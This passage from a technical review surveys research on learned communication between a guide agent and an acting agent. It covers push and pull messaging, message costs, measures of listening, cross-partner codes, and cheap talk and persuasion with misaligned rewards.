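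Part of the learned codes' advantage on the other channels may come simply from a lower error rate. Tung and colleagues also tested a one-step game in which only exact recovery of the message counts, so all errors are equally bad. On the channel with random noise, the learned codes still outperformed the Hamming code, by an average of 1.24 to 3.70 decibels depending on the learning method. A lower error rate cannot explain the improvement on the bit-flipping channel, because no seven-bit code for 16 equally likely messages has a lower error rate than the Hamming code. That improvement must come from adapting to the task, for example by protecting common actions or making mistakes less harmful.

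Channel capacity, the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, predicts the results poorly. On the channel with random noise, Tung and colleagues compared a guide that could send any real numbers, within a limit on average power, with one that could send only +1 or −1. Real numbers helped most when the noise was strong, whereas capacity suggests they should help most when it is weak. When the signal and the noise are equally strong (0 decibels), seven uses of the channel have a capacity of about 3.5 bits with real numbers and 3.4 bits with two values. At 10 decibels, the capacities are about 12.1 and 7.0 bits.

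The task explains much of this. The scout has only 16 actions, so it can use at most four bits per step, and both guides can send more than that when noise is weak. When noise is strong, errors are unavoidable, and a guide that sends real numbers has more freedom to control which errors occur. Capacity also describes what is possible with very long blocks of symbols, whereas the scout has to act after seven symbols.

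### Paying for messages: push and pull

Sending a message can use energy, bandwidth or a person's attention. If each message carries a penalty β, the pair should maximise its return minus β for every message sent. It also matters which agent decides when to communicate. Talli and colleagues compare a push system, in which the guide decides when to send the current state, with a pull system, in which the acting agent decides when to ask for it.

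One of their examples has five states. The acting agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it returns to a base. It can choose a safe round trip that always takes four steps, or gamble on a shortcut that takes two steps half the time and four otherwise. After gambling, the agent has to know which state it has landed in, because the wrong action leaves it stuck.

If the agent always knows whether the gamble worked, the average trip takes three steps, so it earns 1/3 per step instead of 1/4. A guide that pushes needs to send a message only when the gamble has failed, since silence then means it worked. An agent that pulls has to ask after every gamble. A third option is to send a message every second step on a fixed schedule, which includes messages the agent doesn't need.

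| System | Reward per step | Messages per step | Reward minus cost, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages, safe route | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fixed schedule | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Pull | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Push | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

These are long-run averages. The published formulas for the discounted values have the wrong denominator. They use 2(1 − γ² − γ⁴), which is negative when γ is 0.9, instead of 2 − γ² − γ⁴. Correcting this does not change the ranking.

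Talli and colleagues prove that the best push system is always at least as good as the best pull system, which is at least as good as any fixed schedule. An agent that pulls could ask at regular intervals, and a guide that pushes could send its messages when the agent would have asked. But the guide also sees the current state, so it can often do better.

Push is harder to optimise than pull. A pull system has a single decision-maker, and an algorithm can find its best policy in polynomial time, which is impossible in general for push. The faster alternating method can end in babbling. In the five-state example, this happens if the guide starts out silent, because the acting agent then learns to take the safe route. If the guide starts by always transmitting, the pair reaches the best solution. But starting from silence worked better in a simulated control task with ten states, so neither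 starting point is reliable. Both still outperformed the best pull system in that task.

Silence can also take on an inefficient meaning. Suppose the acting agent only has to name which of three states is current, and the states occur with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The guide should stay silent in the common state and send a message in the other two, which takes an average of 0.2 messages per step. If silence instead means one of the rare states, the pair needs an average of 0.9. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, as long as the penalty for a message is smaller than the reward for a correct answer.

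### Letting the learner ask

In *Learning to Request Guidance in Emergent Communication* (Kolb, Lang and colleagues, 2019), a learner decides at each step whether to consult a guide. The learner moves through a small simulated grid and follows instructions such as "Go to the purple ball". The guide has already learned the task and can send nine different messages. The guide sees the same things as the learner, so its advantage comes from its training.

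The learner does not use the shared reward. It learns to imitate an expert's actions, and training passes gradients through both the learner and the guide, much as in DIAL. Its loss for each step is

L = −log p + λg

where p is the probability it gives to the expert's action, and g is 1 if it asks for guidance and 0 otherwise. In the simpler of two tasks, λ was 0.3. Asking is therefore worthwhile if guidance multiplies p by more than e^0.3, or about 1.35. If the guidance would make the learner certain of the right action, it should ask whenever its own p is below 0.74.

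The learner was initially set to ask at every step. It learned faster than a learner without guidance until about the tenth pass through the training data, when it began to ask less often. Its success rate then dipped until about the thirtieth pass, apparently because it had to adjust to acting without the messages. From the fiftieth pass on, it succeeded almost every time and made about 80% of its decisions alone. These results are averages over seven runs.

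The learner's requests were well timed. Kolb and colleagues gave the learner guidance it had not requested and withheld guidance it had, and found that guidance reduced the loss more at the steps where the learner had asked. It asked most often near the beginning of an episode, when it had to find the right direction, and at the end, when it had to turn towards the object. It rarely needed help to move straight ahead. Late in training, unrequested guidance made it less accurate in many runs.

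This learner could become nearly independent because its own observations contained everything it needed to know. An acting agent that cannot see the goal would have to keep asking, no matter how well trained it was.

### Working within a message budget

When the number of messages has a hard limit, agents must decide when to communicate, because each message sent leaves one fewer for later. *Early to Share, Late to Save* (Gupta, Yakolli and Gautam, 2026) studies two agents that follow the same written directions through realistic models of buildings. One agent walks the full route, while the other starts halfway along it, so it sees the area around the goal earlier. The second agent is only partly a guide, because it also acts. Each agent is limited to one, three or five messages per episode.

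To train the rule for sending messages, the researchers first ran the agents without communication. They then marked the steps at which one agent chose wrongly and the other chose correctly, and trained a small network to recognise those steps. This avoids the credit assignment problem but requires knowing the correct action at every step of training.

With a budget of three, the trained rule sent a message in 82.6% of cases during the first three steps and in only 1.3% during the next four. The rule also tended to send messages when the agent was more confident about its next move. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an early message is more valuable because it stays in the receiver's memory and influences every later decision. This could explain why Kolb and colleagues' learner, whose guide's messages applied only to the current action, also asked for help at the end of an episode.

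However, the evidence that early messages are useful is weak. Gupta and colleagues mainly measured how similar the two agents' internal states became. In unfamiliar buildings, the trained rule scored +0.072, no better than sending a message at every step until the budget ran out, which scored +0.078. Sending messages at random times scored +0.020, and sending them when the agent was most uncertain scored +0.017. Never communicating scored +0.016, although the measure is supposed to give the difference from no communication, so this score should be zero.

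Messages hardly changed the agents' success rate. In unfamiliar buildings, the agent on the full route reached the goal in 8.7% of episodes without messages and 8.9% with either three or unlimited messages. Results varied by up to 0.4 percentage points between runs. An agent trained to navigate alone reached the goal in 9.2% of episodes, which contradicts the paper's statement that communication beat this baseline. In familiar buildings, messages slightly lowered the success rate, from 20.9% to 20.1%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may need to navigate reasonably well before communication can help them.

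### When learning to communicate is tractable

Push is harder to optimise than pull because the guide's silence can reveal private information. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, develop a more general theory of what makes such problems hard, based on the information structure, which specifies who knows what and when. The structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one agent's choice affects another agent, the second agent knows everything the first knew when it chose. For example, if the acting agent moves a block that the guide can see, the guide must also know what the acting agent had observed.

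If the structure is not quasi-classical, finding a nearly optimal solution is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is very unlikely to exist. A quasi-classical structure is not enough by itself either. Liu and colleagues add four conditions:

- The agents' combined observations reveal enough about the state.
- Each agent decides what to share using only information that all the agents already have, although what it shares can be private.
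- The agents do not share actions that had no effect on the state.
- If one agent is left out, the others' observations still depend on every aspect of the state.

They prove that dropping any of the last three assumptions makes the problem hard in general. With all four, and some further assumptions about routine information sharing and single-step decisions, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal solution in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

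The second condition rules out a guide that sends a signal only when it sees a breakdown, because the decision to send would depend on what it alone can see. The theory therefore covers systems closer to pull than to push. The fourth condition is even more restrictive for a guide and an acting agent. If only the guide can detect the goal, the acting agent's observations are the same for every goal, and the condition fails. The guarantee then does not apply, although the problem is not necessarily hard for every such pair. The agents in this theory also share actual observations and actions, so they never have to agree on what a symbol means.

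Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on two small standard problems. In Dectiger, two agents have to avoid a door with a tiger behind it, and in Grid3x3, they move on a three-by-three grid. The agents always shared their information after a delay of one step, and could pay to share more of it immediately. The table gives the average reward minus communication costs over 20 runs, for episodes of ten steps:

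| Problem | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Everything shared free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

As expected, results generally improved as the cost of messages fell. The exception is the last figure for Grid3x3, where free access to all the information gave the worst result. Perfect agents could ignore information they did not need, so the problem must lie in the learning, perhaps because the agents had more information to process.

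### When a simple learner escapes babbling

Even if the best code is hard to compute, a simple learner may still find a good one. Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, prove that it does in a one-step game when the acting agent adapts quickly enough. The guide sees a number x, drawn from n equally spaced values between 0 and 1, and sends one of n messages. The acting agent chooses a number y, and both receive −(y − x)². The guide uses Q-learning. The acting agent always knows the guide's current policy and sets y to the average value of x for the message it received.

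Babbling is unstable under these conditions. Suppose x has 21 possible values and the guide sends every message equally often for each of them, so the acting agent always chooses 0.5. By chance, the guide then starts sending message A twice as often when x is 1. The average value of x given message A rises to 11.5/22 ≈ 0.523, and the acting agent learns to choose that value when it receives A. The guide's loss from sending A when x is 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.228, so it sends A more often. When x is 0, the loss rises to 0.273, so the guide sends A less often. Both changes make message A a clearer sign of a high value, which strengthens the same incentives.

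The guide does not necessarily learn a separate message for every value. Calvano and colleagues show that if learning settles down, the values that share a message are next to each other, the middle value has a message to itself, and the sizes of neighbouring groups differ by at most one. With 21 values, the worst pattern has groups of one, two, three and four values on each side of the middle. A group of n neighbouring values has a variance of (n² − 1)/12, measured in squared steps between values, so the average squared error is

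2 × (1 × 0 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.67 + 4 × 1.25) / 21 = 0.71

Without any information, the mean squared error would be (21² − 1)/12 = 36.7. Even the worst stable code achieves 98% of the possible improvement, and this share approaches 100% as the number of values grows. In 1,000 simulations that started from babbling, the guide achieved between 98.0% and 99.5%. When it started with a perfect code, it ended between 98.5% and 99.7%, so it always lost some of its initial distinctions.

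Exploration causes this loss. Suppose the guide has a perfect code but sends a random message 20% of the time. The acting agent allows for this by moving its response towards the middle:

y = 0.8x + 0.2 × 0.5

When x is 0.1, the correct message now produces a response of 0.18, while the message for 0 produces 0.1. The guide does better by exaggerating and sending the message for 0, so 0 and 0.1 end up with the same message. Once groups of values that share a message have formed, they can survive after exploration has almost stopped. When the guide reduced its exploration very slowly, it nearly always found the perfect code.

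The proof also works if the acting agent has to learn, provided it learns faster than the guide. If it learns more slowly, Calvano and colleagues expect communication to be less informative, because the guide would be adapting to outdated responses.

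## What the learned messages mean and whether they carry over

If adding a channel raises a pair's success rate, the agents are probably using it, but the success rate does not show what the messages mean. Researchers can learn more by intervening on a trained pair in two ways. They can change what the guide knows, for example by moving the goal, and see whether its message changes. They can also replace the message while keeping the situation the same, and see whether the acting agent behaves differently. If the code works, the message should change in the first test and the behavior should change in the second.

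### Why informative messages are not enough

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as messages that depend on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening as behaviour that depends on the messages received. They found that positive signalling can occur even when there is no positive listening.

Two agents played a game in which each chose one of two actions. The rewards changed at random every round, and both agents could see the full table of rewards. Before acting, they exchanged messages from a set of four. After training, an agent's message helped to predict its own next action, with a mutual information of 0.202. Other agents were trained with their messages replaced by random ones before delivery. The mutual information was still 0.198, even though the messages these agents sent could not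 have helped anyone.

The cause was that each agent chose its action and its message using the same hidden layers, which learned to separate situations by the best action. Even an untrained message output reflected this separation, with a mutual information of 0.171. Using separate networks for actions and messages reduced this to 0.028. The agents had little reason to listen to the messages, because the table of rewards already let them predict each other's actions.

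A guide that cannot act would not have this problem. But even an untrained network tends to respond differently to different inputs, so a guide's messages may depend on the goal before either agent has learned anything.

To test listening directly, Lowe and colleagues propose the causal influence of communication. In each state s, it measures the mutual information between the message and the acting agent's next action:

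C(s) = Σ_m p(m|s) Σ_a π_B(a|s,m) log [ π_B(a|s,m) / p(a|s) ]

Here p(m|s) is the probability of the message, and p(a|s) is the acting agent's average response over all messages. If an agent goes right with probability 0.7 on message 1 and 0.4 on message 2, and the messages are equally likely, C(s) is 0.046 nats. If the agent always went right on one message and left on the other, C(s) would be log 2, or 0.69 nats. The average of C(s) over states also detects codes whose meanings change from place to place, which the measure used in BuildWorld does not.

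In the games with two actions, the message had almost no influence in 89% of rounds. The published influence scores start at log 4 (1.386) instead of zero, so the average of 1.408 represents an influence of only 0.022.

If the guide always sends the same message in a given state, C(s) is zero there, even if the acting agent would obey any other message. Giving every message equal weight avoids this problem. The formula also covers only the next action, so it misses the effect of a message that the acting agent remembers and uses later.

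The change in reward is still useful evidence. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that success in simple naming games depends on a working code. In richer tasks, one pair may do better than another simply because its acting agent moves more skilfully. Replacing the message with another real one is a fairer test than switching the channel off after training, since a network given an empty message may fail just because it has never received one before.

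*Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening a relatively weak requirement. An agent that reacts to messages in a harmful way also meets it, so passing the listening test does not guarantee that the messages are useful.

### One symbol for a whole route

*Learning to cooperate* applied both tests to a guide that sends one symbol at the start of each episode. The acting agent starts in the centre of a five-by-five grid, which may contain walls. The researchers placed the goal in each free cell in turn and recorded the guide's symbol. They then gave the acting agent each symbol and traced where it went.

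The symbols' meanings depended on how many were available. With four symbols and no walls, each symbol stood for a quarter of the grid, and the acting agent swept through that area, visiting every cell once. With nine symbols, most symbols each stood for goals along a single shortest route. The acting agent followed that route until it reached the goal, so it did not need to know the goal's exact cell.

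Performance in the empty grid improved with more symbols, up to about eight or nine, although there were 24 possible goals. As in the treasure hunt on the smaller grid, the pair needs only one symbol per route, and eight shortest routes from the centre together reach all 24 cells. In a grid with long corridors, four routes were enough, and performance peaked at about four symbols. It dropped with more than five, perhaps because the extra symbols gave the agents more to learn without helping them.

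The acting agent's lack of memory limited which meanings it could use. With three symbols in the corridor grid, one symbol meant "left of the centre". The agent's move depended only on its cell and the symbol, so on entering the left corridor it always turned the same way. It reached the other end only when it made a random exploratory move.

The researchers also trained two guides together, each with two symbols. In the corridor grid, one guide learned to signal up or down and the other left or right, although each saw only the goal and the shared reward, not the other's messages. With five guides, replacing one guide's symbol with a random one reduced performance by 28% to 88%, depending on the guide.

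### A guide for new learners

Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, tested whether a code learned by one agent could help another. Their guide first learned to perform tasks in a simulated grid by imitating an expert. Its network had to compress everything it used to choose an action into one of nine messages, each made of two symbols from a set of three. A new learner then received these messages while imitating the same expert, and the guide continued to adapt.

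The learner could see everything the guide saw and would eventually have mastered the tasks alone, but it learned faster with the guide on all six tasks. This is to be expected because a message often came close to naming the expert's next action. The messages also helped with tasks the guide had not practised. When the new task was to pick up an object in a described location, guides trained on two other tasks were nearly as useful as one trained on that task. Their advantage was smaller when the learner had to put one object next to another. A guide trained on three tasks at once helped as much on each as a guide trained on that task alone.

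The guide's messages depended on whether the target was ahead, to the left or to the right, and they predicted the next action. To test whether the learner was following them, Mul and colleagues replaced the guide's messages with their own at the point in training when causal influence was highest. They sent 500 randomly chosen messages, each strongly associated with one action. The learner took the expected action 76% of the time in one task and 72% in another. When they sent the message for a turn four times, the learner spun around on the spot.

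Some of these actions may have matched by chance. But the researchers sent messages without regard to what was in front of the learner, so it often had a good reason not to obey. In most tasks, the messages influenced the learner less as it improved, much as Kolb and colleagues' learner asked for less help over time.

### An oracle in a realistic building

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (Patel, Wani and colleagues, 2021) moves the problem into 3D models of real buildings. The acting agent has to find up to three coloured cylinders in a given order. It sees colour and depth images from its own position and knows the colour of the next target. The guide, called the oracle, has a map showing every cylinder and the acting agent's position and heading, but does not know which cylinder comes next. The acting agent therefore has to send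 information too, and the agents exchange messages twice before each move.

The researchers compared unstructured messages, which consisted of two real numbers, with structured messages, which consisted of the probabilities of two "words", each with a learned meaning. The table gives the results for tasks with three targets. Efficiency is the share of targets found, reduced for unnecessarily long paths.

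| System | Targets found | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 26% | 16% |
| Random structured messages | 24% | 16% |
| Unstructured messages | 63% | 39% |
| Structured messages | 70% | 50% |
| One agent with both the map and the camera | 70% | 52% |

The pair with structured messages found as many targets as an agent that did not need to communicate. Its advantage over the unstructured pair grew in a test with five targets, a longer task than either pair had trained on. It found 52% of the targets, and the unstructured pair found 26%.

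In the unstructured code, the acting agent's first message helped identify the target's colour. A simple classifier picked the correct one of eight colours from the message's two numbers 69.7% of the time. The guide's second message indicated where the target was relative to the direction the acting agent was facing. A classifier picked the correct one of four angular ranges from this message 58% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

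In the structured code, Patel and colleagues sorted the guide's second message into three groups by the probability of the first word. The groups roughly meant "behind you", "close in front" and "further ahead". This grouping may hide some content, because the agents sent exact probabilities, which can carry finer distinctions than three categories.

The acting agent moved forward 63% of the time after "further ahead" and 44% after "behind you". This difference alone does not prove that the messages affected its movement, because what it saw also varied with the target's position. The researchers therefore sent random messages whenever the target was in view, and performance did not change. When they put a false target in the building but left it off the guide's map, the share of targets found fell to 29%. The acting agent apparently relied on the guide to find the target, then ignored the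 messages once it saw something that looked like the target. A single average of causal influence would hide this change.

### Instructions and descriptions

An instruction, such as "turn left", names an action, while a description, such as "the goal is behind you", states a fact and leaves the choice of action to the acting agent. The two are hard to tell apart when they lead to the same move. If the target is straight ahead, a message could equally well mean "go forward" or "the target is ahead", which is why the code of Mul and colleagues fits both readings. A wall in front of the target would distinguish them, because an instruction would change to "turn left", while a description would stay the same and the acting agent would have to work out the detour.

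By this standard, the BuildWorld codes are mostly instructions, because each message tends to trigger the same action everywhere. The guide's messages in the 3D buildings are descriptions, because they indicate the target's position fairly well but don't determine the next move. The single symbols in *Learning to cooperate* have features of both. Because the acting agent always starts in the same cell, a symbol that names an area also selects a route through it, but the same symbol triggers different moves in different cells.

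Dictating moves is practical for a guide that can send a message at every step, but a guide with a single message has to rely on the acting agent to fill in the details. In an empty five-by-five grid, dictating the four moves to a corner takes 8 bits, at 2 bits per move. Naming one of 24 goal cells takes 4.6 bits, and naming one of the eight shortest routes takes 3.

What each agent can see also matters. To give the right instruction, the guide must know where the acting agent is and what obstacles are in its way. If the guide sends a description instead, the acting agent can look out for obstacles itself, but the guide may still need to know the agent's position. When Patel and colleagues removed the acting agent's position from the guide's map in preliminary tests, the pair failed to learn a useful code.

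A description is useful only to an acting agent that can work out what to do with it. When the agent has no reward to learn from, as in the Architect-Builder Problem, a fixed response to each message is easier to learn. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the studies being compared also differ in other ways.

### Shorter codes for repeated actions

Repeating the same sequence of instructions is tedious, so people invent a name for it, such as "an L-shape" for a particular arrangement of blocks. Thomas, Silvi and colleagues (2024) built a pair of agents that does something similar in *PACE* (Procedural Abstractions for Communicating Efficiently).

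The guide sees a picture of two shapes on a nine-by-nine grid, and the acting agent must build them from horizontal and vertical blocks. The 31 possible shapes give 961 ordered pairs, and the researchers kept 31 of these pairs for testing. At first the guide has only two instructions, "place a horizontal block" and "place a vertical block". The researchers supply the positions, so the agents need to learn only which message stands for which kind of block. Unlike the acting agent in the Architect-Builder Problem, this one trains on the correct next picture after each instruction.

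After a period of practice, the guide searches its building plans for repeated sequences. It adds a new instruction for the one that would shorten the plans most, and the agents practise again. The guide now has several plans for some pictures, and it has to decide whether to use the new instruction before its partner understands it. It rates a plan p by multiplying the values of its instructions:

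Q(p) = Π γ Q(a_i), with γ = 0.99

Q(a_i) is a running estimate of how often the acting agent carries out instruction a_i correctly. After each attempt, it moves halfway towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The factor γ in a plan's rating slightly favours shorter plans. The guide usually picks the plan with the highest rating, but 10% of the time it picks one at random so that new instructions get tried.

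Suppose a new instruction replaces k old ones that the acting agent always understands. The guide prefers it when γQ > γ^k, or

Q > γ^(k−1)

An instruction that replaces two blocks must have a value above 0.99, which takes seven successes in a row because values start at zero. For an instruction that replaces five blocks, the threshold is 0.96, which takes five. The guide therefore waits until its partner has almost mastered a new instruction before using it regularly.

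In 16 runs, the average plan shrank from 9.95 instructions to 4.92. A guide that always used the shortest plan shortened its messages even more, but accuracy dropped sharply with every new instruction and eventually stopped recovering. Thomas and colleagues found that giving new instructions an initial value of 1 instead of 0 caused more errors, because the guide used them too early.

The pair dropped some instructions. For example, it kept one for a tower of two vertical blocks but not one for an H lying on its side. The tower was more than 20 times as common, which gave the acting agent more practice, but it was also simpler, so the example does not show which difference mattered more. The pair adopted fewer new instructions as its vocabulary grew and stopped adding them after about 20 rounds.

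Sending fewer instructions does not always take fewer bits. Choosing between two instructions takes one bit and choosing among 16 takes four, so ten instructions from the small vocabulary need 10 bits, while five from the larger one need 20. Sending fewer instructions still helps if each message has a fixed overhead, such as a moment of someone's attention, or if each instruction must also include a position.

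### Meeting a new partner

A code that works well within one pair may be useless with other partners. Suppose a guide and an acting agent have trained with different partners, and each has learned a one-to-one code for three symbols and three actions. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes, so the two agents have the same one with probability 1/6. They agree on any given symbol with probability 1/3, or on one symbol on average. If the symbols are equally common, the expected success rate is one-third, the same as guessing. With ten symbols and ten actions, they would still agree on only one symbol on average, so the success rate would be 10%.

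Two designers who never meet could still arrive at the same code if the task made one code better than all the others. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) achieves this with messages that take different amounts of energy to send and goals that differ in frequency. For example, a robot might signal by moving an arm, with larger movements using more energy.

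Let one goal occur with probability p₁ and a rarer one with probability p₂, and let two messages cost c₁ and c₂, with c₁ the cheaper. Using the cheap message for the rarer goal instead of the common one raises the average cost by

(p₁ − p₂)(c₂ − c₁)

This is always positive, so the best code assigns the message with the smallest penalty to the most common goal, the message with the next smallest penalty to the second most common goal, and so on.

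This ranking fails when several messages cost the same. In the harder of two tasks, the guide had five goals and 17 messages. One message was the cheapest, and the other 16 fell into four groups of four with equal costs. After ordinary training, agents gave the correct goal an average probability of 0.95 with the partners they had trained with, but 0.24 with new partners. Always guessing the most common goal would have scored 0.44.

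Keeping only the best-trained pairs raised the score with strangers to 0.57, about what we would expect if two strangers used the cost groups correctly but each picked one of the four equivalent messages at random. They would agree on the most common goal every time and on each of the other goals a quarter of the time, for a score of 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.25 = 0.58.

The solution is to give all the messages in a group the same meaning. The algorithm of Bullard and colleagues trains several pairs of agents and looks for ways of relabelling the messages that turn one pair's code into another's. It then trains new pairs while randomly applying these relabellings, so an acting agent learns to respond in the same way to every equivalent message. The agents scored 0.93 both with their own partners and with partners they had not trained with. The score was 0.20 when goals were equally frequent, and 0.27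 when goals were unequal but messages took no effort to send. The method therefore needs goals that differ in frequency and messages that differ in effort, so it would not help with buttons that are all equally easy to press.

An agent can also infer its partner's code during the task. In *Learning to communicate in a decentralized environment* (Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein, 2006), each agent has its own language and assigns probabilities to possible translations of its partner's messages. It acts on the most likely translation, observes the result and updates the probabilities.

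In the three-symbol example, an acting agent can begin by treating all six codes as equally likely. If the guide sends x and the agent tries action A and fails, the agent can rule out the two codes in which x means A. If the guide repeats each symbol until the agent gets it right, the agent learns the whole code after 1.5 mistakes on average and three at most. Learning takes longer when results are less certain. If the right action works 90% of the time and a wrong one 20%, one failure of A after x lowers the probability that x means A from 0.33 to 0.06.

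Like calibration-free brain-computer control, this approach depends on a limited list of plausible meanings. The outcomes must also be informative. Goldman and colleagues require that whenever an agent favours a wrong meaning, its next observation makes the true meaning more likely than the wrong one. They also assume that the agents already know how to act once they understand each other. Early mistakes can do lasting harm if they lead to a state the agents cannot come back from.

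By their standard, two agents have learned to communicate if, from some point on, they do as well as agents with a shared language would. A wrong translation is acceptable if it never affects the result.

When the new partner will be a person, designers can train the acting agent with an artificial partner that has the knowledge the person will have. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) uses a game in which two players must collect one of two kinds of fruit, and only the guide knows which. Unlike the guides above, this one can move and collect fruit itself, but it has no separate communication channel, so the acting agent has to infer the goal from the guide's movements.

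In a simpler version with shapes instead of fruit, the researchers penalised the guide for moving. The assistant then learned to recognise the goal from a single step by the guide, or from the guide staying still, and earned most of the reward. In another version, the assistant learned to ask about an object by moving next to it within the guide's view. The guide stepped closer only if the assistant should collect the object.

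Ten people who knew nothing about the project then replaced the artificial guide in the fruit game. Each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 with an assistant and 3.8 alone, while the artificial pairs averaged 4.6. The assistant collected the wrong kind of fruit in 12% of the games with people. The remaining games averaged 4.7, so the shortfall came from misreading people's intentions rather than from poor coordination afterwards. The averages imply a score of about 0.5 in the misread games, much lower than the 3.8 people scored alone.

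Woodward and colleagues attribute the errors to habits the assistant developed with its training partner. In one version of the game, for example, each artificial pair always made its first move in the same direction, but the direction differed from pair to pair. They suggest training each assistant with many partners.

### Success without shared interpretation

Even agents that always succeed together may interpret their signals differently. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Successful Misunderstandings*, trained two agents that took turns as guide and acting agent. The guide saw a red or green light, and its partner had to open or close a switch in a separate room. Both received 1 for the right action and −1 for the wrong one. The guide never saw what its partner did, and neither agent knew which action went with which colour.

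After 10,000 episodes, the pairs always succeeded. In about half of the episodes, however, the guide would have taken the other action if it had received its own signal. The following code shows how this can happen when red requires "open" and green requires "close":

| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | Response to x | Response to y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | Close | Open |
| B | y | x | Open | Close |

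When A sees red, it sends x and B correctly opens the switch. When B sees red, it sends y and A opens the switch. The pair passes both tests of meaning, because each agent's signals depend on the light and its partner's actions depend on the signals. But if A received x, its own signal for red, it would close the switch. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, calls such a code asymmetric and suggests that the agents have separate codes rather than a common language.

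The problem appears when a third agent, C, joins. A uses x for red and B uses it for green, so any fixed response to x will be wrong for one of them. Likewise, one of them will misread any fixed signal C uses for a color. As long as A and B keep their codes, C can succeed in only half of its interactions. After another 10,000 episodes, the average reward across all runs was 0.80, a success rate of 90%, but this includes the runs in which A and B already shared an interpretation.

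Groups of three agents that all interacted with each other from the start almost always avoided the problem. Their average reward was 0.99, and 98% of the time the acting agent did what the guide would have done. If agents A, B and C all understand each other, B must read signals the way both A and C send them, so A and C send signals the same way. A also understands C, so A must read signals the way it sends them. When two of the three agents never interacted, this argument no longer applied, and misunderstandings were as common as in pairs.

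A guide and an acting agent with fixed roles never use their code in the other direction, so they would not notice such a mismatch unless the acting agent later had to guide someone else. If two agents need to share an interpretation, Kondylidis and colleagues recommend starting with a third agent, which can leave once the code is established.

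## When the guide wants something else

An acting agent that shares the guide's reward can trust every message it understands. If the guide has a different goal, the acting agent also has to consider why the guide sent the message. What the acting agent can believe then depends on whether the guide can commit in advance to a rule for choosing messages.

In cheap talk, the guide makes no commitment. It sees the situation and then sends whichever message serves it best, and sending a message does not itself reduce its reward. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard analysis of this case. In persuasion, the guide commits to a rule for sending messages before it sees the situation, and the acting agent knows the rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) works out how much a guide can gain this way.

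### One recommendation, with and without a promise

Suppose an action is good with probability 0.3. The acting agent earns 1 for taking a good action or refusing a bad one, and 0 otherwise, so it takes the action if it believes the action is good with probability at least one half. The guide knows whether the action is good, but earns 1 whenever the acting agent takes it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version, the guide is a prosecutor who always wants a conviction and the acting agent is a judge.

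Without commitment, no message can get the acting agent to take the action. If one could, the guide would send it for bad actions as well as good ones. The message would then leave the chance that the action is good at 0.3, so the acting agent should refuse. The pair therefore keeps babbling, and in this case there is no better code.

With commitment, the guide can promise to recommend every good action and a share x of the bad ones. After a recommendation, the chance that the action is good is

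P(good|recommended) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

This equals one half when x = 3/7. The acting agent is then just willing to follow the recommendation, and it takes the action with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, compared with 0.3 under an honest guide.

No other rule does better. The acting agent's estimate of the chance, averaged over all the messages it might receive, must equal the original 0.3. The agent takes the action only when its estimate is at least 0.5, so it can take the action at most 0.3/0.5 = 60% of the time.

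The acting agent gains nothing from this advice, though honest advice would make it right every time. If it ignored the guide and always refused, it would be right 70% of the time. If it follows the guide, it is also right 70% of the time, on all the good actions (30%) and the bad ones that the guide does not recommend (40%).

The promise has to be enforceable because the guide would gain by breaking it whenever the rule forbids recommending a bad action. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of an investigation. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) mentions two other sources of commitment: a reputation built over repeated dealings, and institutional rules such as a university's grading policy.

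### When interests partly agree

Cheap talk can convey something if the conflict is mild. In Sobel and Crawford's best-known example, the guide sees a number x between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The acting agent wants to choose y = x, while the guide wants it to choose y = x + b. In equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its own policy, the guide reveals only which of several intervals contains x. As Garrido-Merchán explains, the largest possible number of intervals is the largest whole number N for which

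2bN(N − 1) < 1

A bias b of 0.05 allows three intervals and a bias of 0.1 allows two. From 0.25 upwards, only babbling remains.

With b = 0.1, the boundary between the two intervals is at 0.3. The acting agent chooses the midpoint of the reported interval, either 0.15 or 0.65. A guide that sees exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is equally far from both. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response, and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to misreport the interval. If it reported the exact number instead, it would have an incentive to add 0.1, and the acting agent would stop taking its reports literally.

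Garrido-Merchán treats this bound as a hard limit on what agents with conflicting rewards can learn to communicate, however wide the channel. The limit applies to stable codes, but a code that keeps changing can convey more. Calvano and colleagues prove that their Q-learning guide never settles on a stable code when it prefers higher values than the acting agent does. In their simulations, the guide used one message for all values above a threshold and nearly a separate message for each value below it. It kept exaggerating by sending the message for the next value up, and the acting agent kept adjusting its interpretation. Both agents earned more than in the best equilibrium of Crawford and Sobel's model. As in the shared-interest case, the analysis assumes that the acting agent either knows the guide's current policy or learns faster than the guide.

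### Markov signalling games

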